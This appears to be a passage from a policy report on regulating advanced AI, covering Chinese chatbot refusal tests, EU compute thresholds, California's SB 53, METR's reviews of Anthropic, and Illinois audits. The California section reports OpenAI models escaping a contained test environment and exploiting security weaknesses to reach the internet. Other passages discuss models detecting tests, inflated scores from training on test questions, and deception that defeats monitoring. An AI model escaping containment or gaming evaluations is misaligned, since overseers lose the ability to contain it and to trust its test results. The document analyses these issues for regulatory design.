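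Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the process using official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. A company that wants to launch a public chatbot submits its self-assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials accounts so they can question the model before launch. If the officials are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again. The company cannot formally fail, but it can be stuck in this cycle for a long time.

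Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that firms merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan writes that regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety. Sheehan is probably right about public chatbots, because Bit Wise found that officials can keep a product offline.

The published pass marks are a minimum. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, cites NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, as saying that provincial regulators often demand higher scores. NetEase recommends a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent.

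By August 2024, 190 models had completed the filing. The figure was 346 services in March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and 988 in June 2026, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*. The CAC does not publish unsuccessful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many services the tests have stopped.

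Together, the standard and the filing process have all six parts of a performance requirement, and the sanction is severe because a company that does not satisfy the regulator cannot launch. The test method is the weakest part because the standard states how many questions to ask and on which subjects, but the provider decides how hard they are.

### What the numbers measure

A sample of 1,000 questions gives a precise result. If a model scores 90 per cent, the margin of error is about two points either way. But the score also depends on the difficulty of the questions. Take a model that gives acceptable answers to 99 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones. If h is the share of hard questions, it passes when

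0.99(1 − h) + 0.60h ≥ 0.90,

which means that up to 23 per cent of the questions can be hard. A provider whose model fails with 30 per cent could replace some of them with easier ones.

The average can also hide complete failure on a particular risk. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum of 20 on privacy, a model that failed all 20 would lose one percentage point. It could fail every question on ten such risks and still score 90 per cent if all its other answers were acceptable.

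TC260-003 also does not limit how many times a provider may redraw the random sample of test questions. A model that answers 30 of the 500 questions it should refuse has a refusal rate of 94 per cent and ought to fail. If tested on a random sample of 300, it would still pass about one time in six. With five draws, the provider would have a 60 per cent chance of at least one pass to report.

The tests do not measure resistance to attack. According to Bit Wise, they use plain questions and do not require testers to try to trick the model, although a separate Chinese standard covers adversarial attacks. The 90 per cent threshold applies to the model's output before any filtering, which may be why the standard tolerates one bad answer in ten.

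Most of the required questions are about prohibited content. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 concern politics or discrimination. TC260-003 also told providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but included no test for any of these. According to Bit Wise, the draft of the national standard dropped the passage. The 2025 standard does require regular checks for backdoors, but the assessor only looks for a written method and records of the checks.

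China set numbers mainly where the state itself decides which answers are right. An official can judge whether a reply about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests is acceptable by comparing it with the official view. That method cannot establish whether a model would help a novice build a weapon or whether a heart monitor is robust. So although China's experience shows that a government can impose a pass mark using a crude test, it is weak evidence that European standards bodies could have done the same for robustness.

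### How the approved models behave

Chatbots that have completed the filing behave much as the political questions require. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports on a PNAS Nexus study in which Chinese models were more likely than others to refuse politically charged questions or answer them inaccurately. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's, using accounts located in New York and prompts in simplified Chinese. All three kept strictly to the government's narratives.

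These studies cannot isolate the effect of the pass marks, because the companies also filter training data and block keywords, and officials run their own tests. They also cover only the political part of the standard. The standard sets a pass mark for avoiding prohibited content but none for general accuracy, so a provider that has to choose between the two has a reason to accept inaccurate answers like those in the studies.

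### The case for setting numbers early

The Chinese approach gives companies a definite target. A start-up can work out from the standard how many questions it needs and what score to reach, whereas a European provider has to guess what an authority will consider an "appropriate level" of robustness. TC260-003 also allowed some flexibility, since a provider could use a different measure if it proved that measure was equally safe, or submit a plan for meeting a requirement it had missed.

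Chinese regulators also revised the rules quickly, turning a technical document into a national standard in 14 months, while the first European standard for high-risk AI took more than three years. The revision removed at least one rigid number. The 2024 document required providers to act against users who entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers set these limits themselves.

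The 90 per cent figure stayed the same, and neither document's main text explains why it was chosen. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have to pass the test, helped draft the 2025 standard. Unlike the European committee, the Chinese committee published its drafters' names and organisations.

### Computing-power thresholds

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and California's laws use the same figure.

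Developers can calculate this number before they start training. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just above. Because developers reserve computing power in advance, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting to cross the line, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains.

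Training a safe model on two trillion more tokens would hardly make it dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because a model's abilities are already an imperfect guide to its risk and compute is even less directly related to it. But compute is relatively easy to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses the threshold as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. Errors in a filter are less serious than errors in a safety test. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model below it.

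A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ training operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Many of the 165 will by then be far from the most capable. Developers can also get more capability from less training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or tries many answers. The thresholds don't count the computing a model uses after training.

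Regulators also depend on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism for checking reported training compute. Epoch AI, which tracks large models from outside, identifies models that may have crossed the compute threshold by looking for benchmark scores at least as high as those of the weakest models known to have crossed it. This reverses the law's approach, which treats high compute as a sign of ability.

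The AI Act tells the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, but this does not ensure that it will do so in time. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

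### Gaming a fixed test

In the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, diesel engines that had passed a precise, scientifically sound laboratory test for American emissions limits emitted more than 40 times the permitted pollution on the road, defeating the purpose of the rule. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, note that the deception lasted nearly seven years and repeated an earlier one. In the 1990s, manufacturers programmed heavy truck engines to meet the limits at the speeds and loads used in the test. On long drives, the software switched to saving fuel, which caused the trucks to emit more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides.

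Coglianese and Nash trace both cases to the flexibility that makes performance requirements attractive. A firm that can choose how to meet a requirement can choose a method that works only during the test. In *The Law of the Test*, their longer study of the truck engines, they advise regulators to be less enthusiastic about such requirements and to watch constantly for evasion.

The Independent Institute disputes that the truck makers cheated, arguing that their engines met the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) standards exactly on the agency's own tests. Regulators can address this objection by banning evasion separately. One American regulation for heavy vehicles, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), bans "defeat devices" and lets the regulator look for them under any conditions a driver could reasonably expect to encounter.

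AI models share several features with these cases. Developers know the form of the test in advance, they control the software that determines how the product behaves, and passing can make the product less attractive. Volkswagen could not meet the limits without losing performance, and a chatbot that refuses more questions annoys its users.

But a developer can game a test without building anything like a defeat device. The Chinese standard suggests that providers optimise a model on a bank of risky questions and then retest it. This is ordinary safety training, and it may well improve the model's answers to similar questions. However, the standard's rules on training and testing do not require providers to keep the training questions out of the test, so questions the model has already trained on can inflate the reported score. A model may also detect a test even if nobody programmed it to.

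A ban on defeat devices would therefore solve only part of the problem. A legislature could forbid developers from training on the official test questions or making a model behave differently for the regulator. To prove a violation, the regulator would need access to training records and a way to distinguish practising for the test from legitimate training on the same subjects.

### Secret, changing and later tests

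Developers cannot train on test questions that are kept secret. The CAC's own pre-launch tests rely partly on this, since it does not publish its questions. But secrecy also makes it less clear what developers must do to pass, which the standard was meant to specify. Euronews (2024) cites a Chinese company that failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after some guesswork. Secrecy has also created business for agencies that prepare models for the test, according to Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*.

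Test questions are also hard to keep secret. When officials test a model through an account on the company's servers, the company can record every question. The authority could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but it would then have to buy the hardware and protect the weights from theft.

Changing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks. If an authority replaced 2,000 questions a month and each took 20 minutes to write and check, it would need about 670 hours of work a month, or more than four full-time staff. The new questions must also be as hard as the old ones. If a model scores 91 per cent in June and 88 in July, the July questions may have been harder. The authority could test several reference models on both sets and adjust the pass mark, but this would cost more and make the pass mark less predictable.

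The EPA introduced unpredictable tests after the Volkswagen scandal. According to EHS Daily Advisor, the agency varied the standard test cycles or used new ones, and found defeat devices at one or more other manufacturers. AI testers could similarly rephrase questions or put them in a longer conversation. A company could then fail even after passing every test it had been able to run itself.

Checks after release measure how a product behaves in real use, but some of the harm has already happened by then. For a chatbot, they may also require someone to read users' private conversations. Regulators usually have to allow for less controlled conditions, too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* shows how such allowances make on-road limits for trucks looser than laboratory limits. If the law allowed a chatbot one harmful answer in 1,000, and the regulator added 50 per cent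 for unusual use and another 0.5 per 1,000 for reviewers' mistakes, the enforceable limit would be two in 1,000, twice the number in the law.

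## Do disclosure duties do the work of safety requirements?

A disclosure duty sets no pass mark, so lawmakers avoid the risk of choosing a bad one. They expect the duty to make products safer indirectly, in four steps. First, a firm publishes accurate information. Second, someone able to act on it reads it. Third, that reader's response hurts the firm, for instance because customers leave or a prosecutor sues. Fourth, the firm changes its conduct to avoid that harm.

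Disclosure works only if all four steps happen. If each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, all four happen only about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). A performance requirement also depends on inspectors and penalties, but it can work without anyone outside the authority reading anything.

### When disclosure works

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 policies that require organisations to publish information for a specific purpose. They concluded that such policies work when the information fits into the habits of both its users and the firms that disclose it. Users must get it when they make a decision, in a form they can use. Firms must be able to notice how users respond and have a reason to react. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions well, because diners see it before sitting down and the owner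 notices if they stay away. But *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same research found disclosures are often ineffective or even counterproductive, because the information is poor or firms find loopholes.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails, whatever the subject. Each document contains more than most people can absorb, and people receive too many to study them all. Simpler forms help less than reformers hope, because the choice itself is still complicated. Lawmakers keep using disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people.

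Their main examples are borrowers, patients and others who face unfamiliar choices. The documents that AI developers publish also have expert readers, such as journalists, rival companies and watchdog groups, and one careful reader can inform everybody else. This satisfies the second step, but an expert who finds a problem still needs some way to impose consequences on the firm.

### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

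Restaurant grades were long the best evidence that the whole chain can work. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display, with A for an inspection score of 90 or more, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the effects in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003).

Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades. Where the cards were compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. Scores might have risen because inspectors became more generous to restaurants just below 90, not because kitchens were cleaner, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and foodborne illnesses with digestive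 disorders that do not come from food. They concluded that the grades had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20 per cent.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined this finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They extended the hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report to the authorities. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced its grades. As a placebo test, they applied the same method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading, and found the same "effect".

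Suppose Los Angeles and a comparison area each normally have 100 admissions a month, and an outbreak raises the Los Angeles figure to 125 shortly before the grades are introduced. When the outbreak ends, Los Angeles returns to 100, while the comparison area stays at 100 throughout. Los Angeles admissions then appear to have fallen by 20 per cent relative to the comparison area because of the grades, even though the grades had no effect.

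The grades may still have helped despite the later study's findings. A smaller benefit could be hard to detect in hospital records, and diners may well have avoided restaurants with a C. But without the hospital result, it is unclear whether scores rose because kitchens were cleaner or because inspectors were more lenient. This gap is serious because the conditions were unusually favourable for disclosure. Public inspectors gave each restaurant a single letter grade, which customers saw at the door. AI developers mostly write their own disclosures, which are long and cover dangers that may never affect the customer choosing a chatbot.

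### Three gaps in AI disclosure

Shen and colleagues examine laws that require developers to disclose their training data, and find three common fallacies.

A disclosure law has a "specification gap" when it requires too little information for its stated purpose. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information. But a patient who wants to know whether a company trained on her medical history would need to query the dataset itself, which no current law lets her do.

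Disclosure rules have an "enforcement gap" when nobody checks what firms publish. Shen and colleagues describe how poorly American regulators have policed nutrition labels, which AI researchers often cite as a model. In random samples taken in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Federal agencies later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

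The remaining problem is an "outcome gap", in which firms publish what the law demands and carry on as before.

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, has stronger enforcement than AB 2013. The attorney general enforces SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, and a violation would probably cost at most $2,500 under the state's general law on unfair competition. But SB 53 still leaves much unspecified. A developer can satisfy the law with a summary saying that the developer assessed the risk of biological misuse and found it acceptable. To judge that conclusion, a reader would need to know which tasks the testers used, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and what results they got.

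Neel Guha and colleagues compared disclosure with registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). According to Shen and colleagues' summary, they found that disclosure duties may be feasible and cheap to adopt without giving consumers protection they can act on. Licensing and auditing are stricter, but a licensing body needs criteria for refusing a licence, and an auditor needs a standard to audit against. Disclosure is easier largely because regulators can require it without first settling such criteria or standards.

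Developers' disclosure record before SB 53 was poor. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly scorecard, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The new edition changed some questions and added companies, so the fall does not prove that each firm became more secretive. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle. The Index suggests that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, pressure from readers deters conspicuous secrecy but is not enough to make firms open about how they test, one of the areas where the Index found them weak.

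### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking it when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is" (Fortune, 2026). A company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

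*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that by September the group was alleging at least three breaches. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires. The company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign a tier from one to three for each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

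OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had published assessments under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. According to the Midas Project, however, that policy does not include an assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers internally, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

These allegations show both the strength and the weakness of a law that enforces a firm's own promises. Anyone could find the alleged breach by comparing public documents, without access to the model or an agreed test. But the allegations concern missing paperwork. If OpenAI had used weak tests to assign every model to the lowest tier, outsiders would have found a violation much harder to prove. The penalty for three proven violations would be at most $3 million.

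California acted more forcefully over an actual incident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. In August, the state opened a formal investigation into what it calls the Hugging Face incident, after a platform for sharing AI models. It subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued in November, and *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

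The suit concerns OpenAI's actions as well as its statements, and it is unclear how far the suit depends on SB 53. A state can also sue over deception or dangerous conduct under older laws. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack, an omission that the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called a mistake. This is probably because the law generally counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt. The public learned of the hack anyway, but might not learn of the next one if the company involved keeps quiet.

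### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports tests disclosure under better conditions than SB 53 provides, because Anthropic published long reports and an expert reader saw much of the evidence behind them.

The most important dispute concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that a model reaches it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the speed-up below a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relayed this to investors, describing the work as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

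The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate of the speed-up just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

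A figure of 1.97 is less than two, so a ban on false statements would hardly apply. The public wording was still misleading, because it placed the company below its own threshold and left out how uncertain that was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In METR's view, the August report had understated the acceleration.

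METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help competitors speed up their own work.

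The unredacted evidence supports a wide range of estimates. METR's main public measure, a score combining many benchmarks, rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 is well past the threshold. METR also believed that AI now accounted for most of the speed-up, but Cotra notes that its reasons were redacted. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

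Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight, because if the evidence contains methods for speeding up AI research, publishing it could increase the danger the report was meant to assess. Companies also have a commercial interest in secrecy. When xAI sued to block AB 2013, it argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Disclosure duties work poorly for such evidence because the details that would let readers check a claim may also help competitors, whereas a public inspector could read the same files in confidence.

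The arrangement also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to give any assessor access. From August to October, METR received benchmark results for unreleased models and internal measurements of training progress, and it interviewed staff, but the company could refuse individual requests. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and METR expected different terms in future. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review of a risk report, but had not done so for the August one, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

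Outside review did produce some corrections. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. A staff survey was too small and too crude to show much, and the report had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report. The process worked as intended, in that the report was published, experts reviewed it and a response followed, but the response improved the report without making the model safer.

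Anthropic also changed its public position after the November reviews. It had already told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR may have had little to do with this change. Securities law lets investors sue over misleading filings, so a mistake in this disclosure can be expensive for the company.

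In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wanted Congress to subpoena the company for the rest, which would replace disclosure with compulsory inspection.

### What disclosure supplies

The best argument for disclosure is that lawmakers need information before they can write stricter rules. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. They defend SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies while government bodies check what companies claim.

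Voluntary reports already supply some of this evidence. Anthropic's August report disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company therefore revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. An engineer writing a standard could learn from such a failure that providers should regularly test whether their classifiers are running. But the report is 186 pages long, so it probably takes an expert to find the passage.

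Reports are more useful for setting a numerical safety requirement when they measure the same thing. Twelve reported incidents could mean that a model is dangerous or that a very large number of people use it. A regulator could solve much of this problem by prescribing a form. The European Commission has done so for summaries of training data, whereas AB 2013 lets each company choose its own format.

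SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, who can reveal what outside readers can't learn from a company's documents, such as that the tests behind a published summary never took place. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group who qualify. The law's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a colleague skip a security check may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower protections.

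### Stepping stone or substitute

Disclosure has led to a technical requirement before. From 2006, American food companies had to list trans fat, a harmful fat, on their labels. Many changed their recipes, and the FDA estimated that trans fat consumption fell by about 78 per cent between 2003 and 2012. In 2015 the agency decided to remove the main source, partially hydrogenated oils, from the food supply, and most manufacturers had to comply by 2018. The labels probably made this easier, because many products had already changed.

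Trans fat was easier to regulate than AI risk because chemists could measure it in grams, doctors had good evidence of the harm, and manufacturers had other oils to use. Even so, the ban came 12 years after the labeling requirement. Labels for salt and sugar, which are as easy to measure, have not led to similar bans.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This is weak evidence for the stepping-stone theory, which predicts that later laws will require more than the first. New York is closer to a counterexample, because text taken mostly from California's law replaced its ban on unreasonably risky releases. California's law gave the governor a finished alternative, which made it easier to refuse the ban and still sign an AI safety law. But without that alternative she might have vetoed the whole bill, so it would be wrong to say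 that New York lost its ban because of SB 53.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that mandated disclosure can crowd out better regulation because it lets lawmakers respond to a problem without solving it. The same could happen with AI. A legislator who voted for a transparency law can tell voters that the state now regulates dangerous models, and companies can point to their published frameworks when someone proposes a stricter bill.

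Disclosure can also increase the pressure for rules when it reveals something alarming. After the hack at OpenAI, Wiener publicly regretted the limits of his own law, and METR's findings prompted the call for a subpoena. So far the pressure has come mostly from an incident that SB 53 did not cover and a review that it did not require. The law's contribution will be easier to judge from 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly summaries of the incidents companies report. If legislators use those summaries to write a testable rule, the defenders of SB 53 will have a good argument.

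### Functions of a technical requirement

A technical requirement does several jobs at once, and disclosure can take over some of them.

| Function | Can disclosure perform it? |
|---|---|
| Give an authority something to hold the firm to | Yes, if the firm's promises are specific |
| Bring failures and incidents to light | Partly, because definitions are narrow and some firms may keep quiet |
| Collect data for future standards | Partly, if all firms report the same measures |
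| Let outsiders check a safety claim | Rarely, because firms can withhold the evidence |
| Tell a firm how safe its model has to be | No |
| Stop a dangerous model before its release | No |
| Set a minimum for every firm | No |

The lack of a minimum safety standard matters most for the least careful firms. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that its safeguards will withstand ten hours of expert attack, and testers break them in eight. Another promises only "appropriate safeguards", which testers break in ten minutes. Under SB 53, California would have a better case against the first developer, although its safeguards lasted 48 times as long. A rule requiring five hours of resistance would allow the first developer's model and block the second's.

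## What can be enforced while agreed tests are missing?

Without an agreed test, an authority cannot win a case by showing that a model scored below a legal limit. What it must prove instead depends on the instrument legislators have given it.

| Instrument | Example | What the authority has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audit | Illinois, from 2028 | That the developer hired no auditor or broke its own safety framework |
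| Open-ended duty | Article 55 of the EU's AI Act | That the developer did too little about serious risks |
| Power to block a release | A draft bill in the US Senate | That the model is unsafe, if the developer goes to court |
| Voluntary standard | The White House accord of September 2026 | Nothing, because no legal duty exists |

### Audits against a developer's own framework

Illinois was the third American state to regulate the developers of the most advanced models, and the first to require outside audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It covers the same large frontier developers as California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework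 and start hiring an auditor every year.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements. As in California, the developer decides what to promise in its framework and must then keep those promises. The law sets no thresholds for dangerous abilities, so a developer with a weak framework can pass the audit.

Suppose a company promises that a safety committee will consider the results of its biological tests before each release. The results are alarming, and the committee considers them but releases the model anyway. An auditor who reads the test results and the meeting minutes has no deviation to report, because the company promised only that the committee would consider the results.

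A company can also change the promise. If it expects its next model to cross one of its own thresholds, it can raise the threshold, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval to do this, though critics would probably notice.

Some commitments in existing frameworks are too vague to violate. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the example "we may also solicit external expert input" and points out that nobody can meaningfully audit such language.

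Where a framework is specific, the audit can give the state useful evidence. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict reading to its own premises and forbid copies. If the report shows that the developer broke its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

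However, the attorney general sees less than the auditor because the developer redacts the report before sending it. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision explicitly giving any state body a right to the full version. The developer may redact only what it needs to, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, and must keep the original for years. A court could presumably order the developer to hand over the original in a lawsuit, but the attorney general would first need enough evidence to sue.

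Three technology trade groups opposed the bill, while Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the trade groups called the audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards. The Center replies that the 2028 start leaves time to develop them, and that the law will create demand for auditors. It also argues that the audit can work without a safety standard because the auditor only checks whether the developer followed its own framework. This answers the objection, but it also makes a clean audit report weak evidence that the model is safe.

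### How much an audit can establish

Two auditors can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may still miss | Expected readiness |
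|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | The model's answers and a limited set of internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months | Also some of the model's internals, training logs, decision records and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
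| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, systems and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware and sites, at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels are uncertain and based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon after January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

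The levels matter to an enforcer because they determine which broken promises an audit would reveal. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for hacking ability before staff may use it. An AAL-1 auditor might read the policy and the test report for one model, and would largely take the company's word for the rest. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the tests and compare the dates in the release records. Only an auditor at AAL-3 or above would be likely to discover a further model that the company had trained in secret.

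Illinois does not require a particular assurance level. The auditor's right to all reasonably necessary material and the duty to assess internal controls suggest something like AAL-2. But the law refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which do not yet exist for frontier AI as they do for company accounts. A developer could therefore argue that a few weeks of audit work was enough.

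Price may influence that choice. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. A company that skipped its first Illinois audit would face a fine of at most $1 million, about the price of an AAL-2 audit. The fine alone would hardly make the audit worth buying, but the higher penalty for repeat violations and the bad publicity might.

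Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to check a company against regulations and the industry's best practices, not only against its own policies. Auditors could choose their own metrics and criteria. An auditor with this freedom could criticise the committee that ignored alarming test results.

This only moves the task of setting a standard from the legislature to the auditor. One auditor might accept an hour of resistance to expert attackers while another demanded ten, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent this, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve this body's standards, much as it does for the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Illinois has no such body. It forbids financial ties between the developer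 and the auditor, and payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

### The open-ended duties in Article 55

The AI Act imposes stronger duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 55, they must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The article sets no limit on how much risk may remain. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum would be $600 million, 200 times the maximum penalty in Illinois for a repeat violation.

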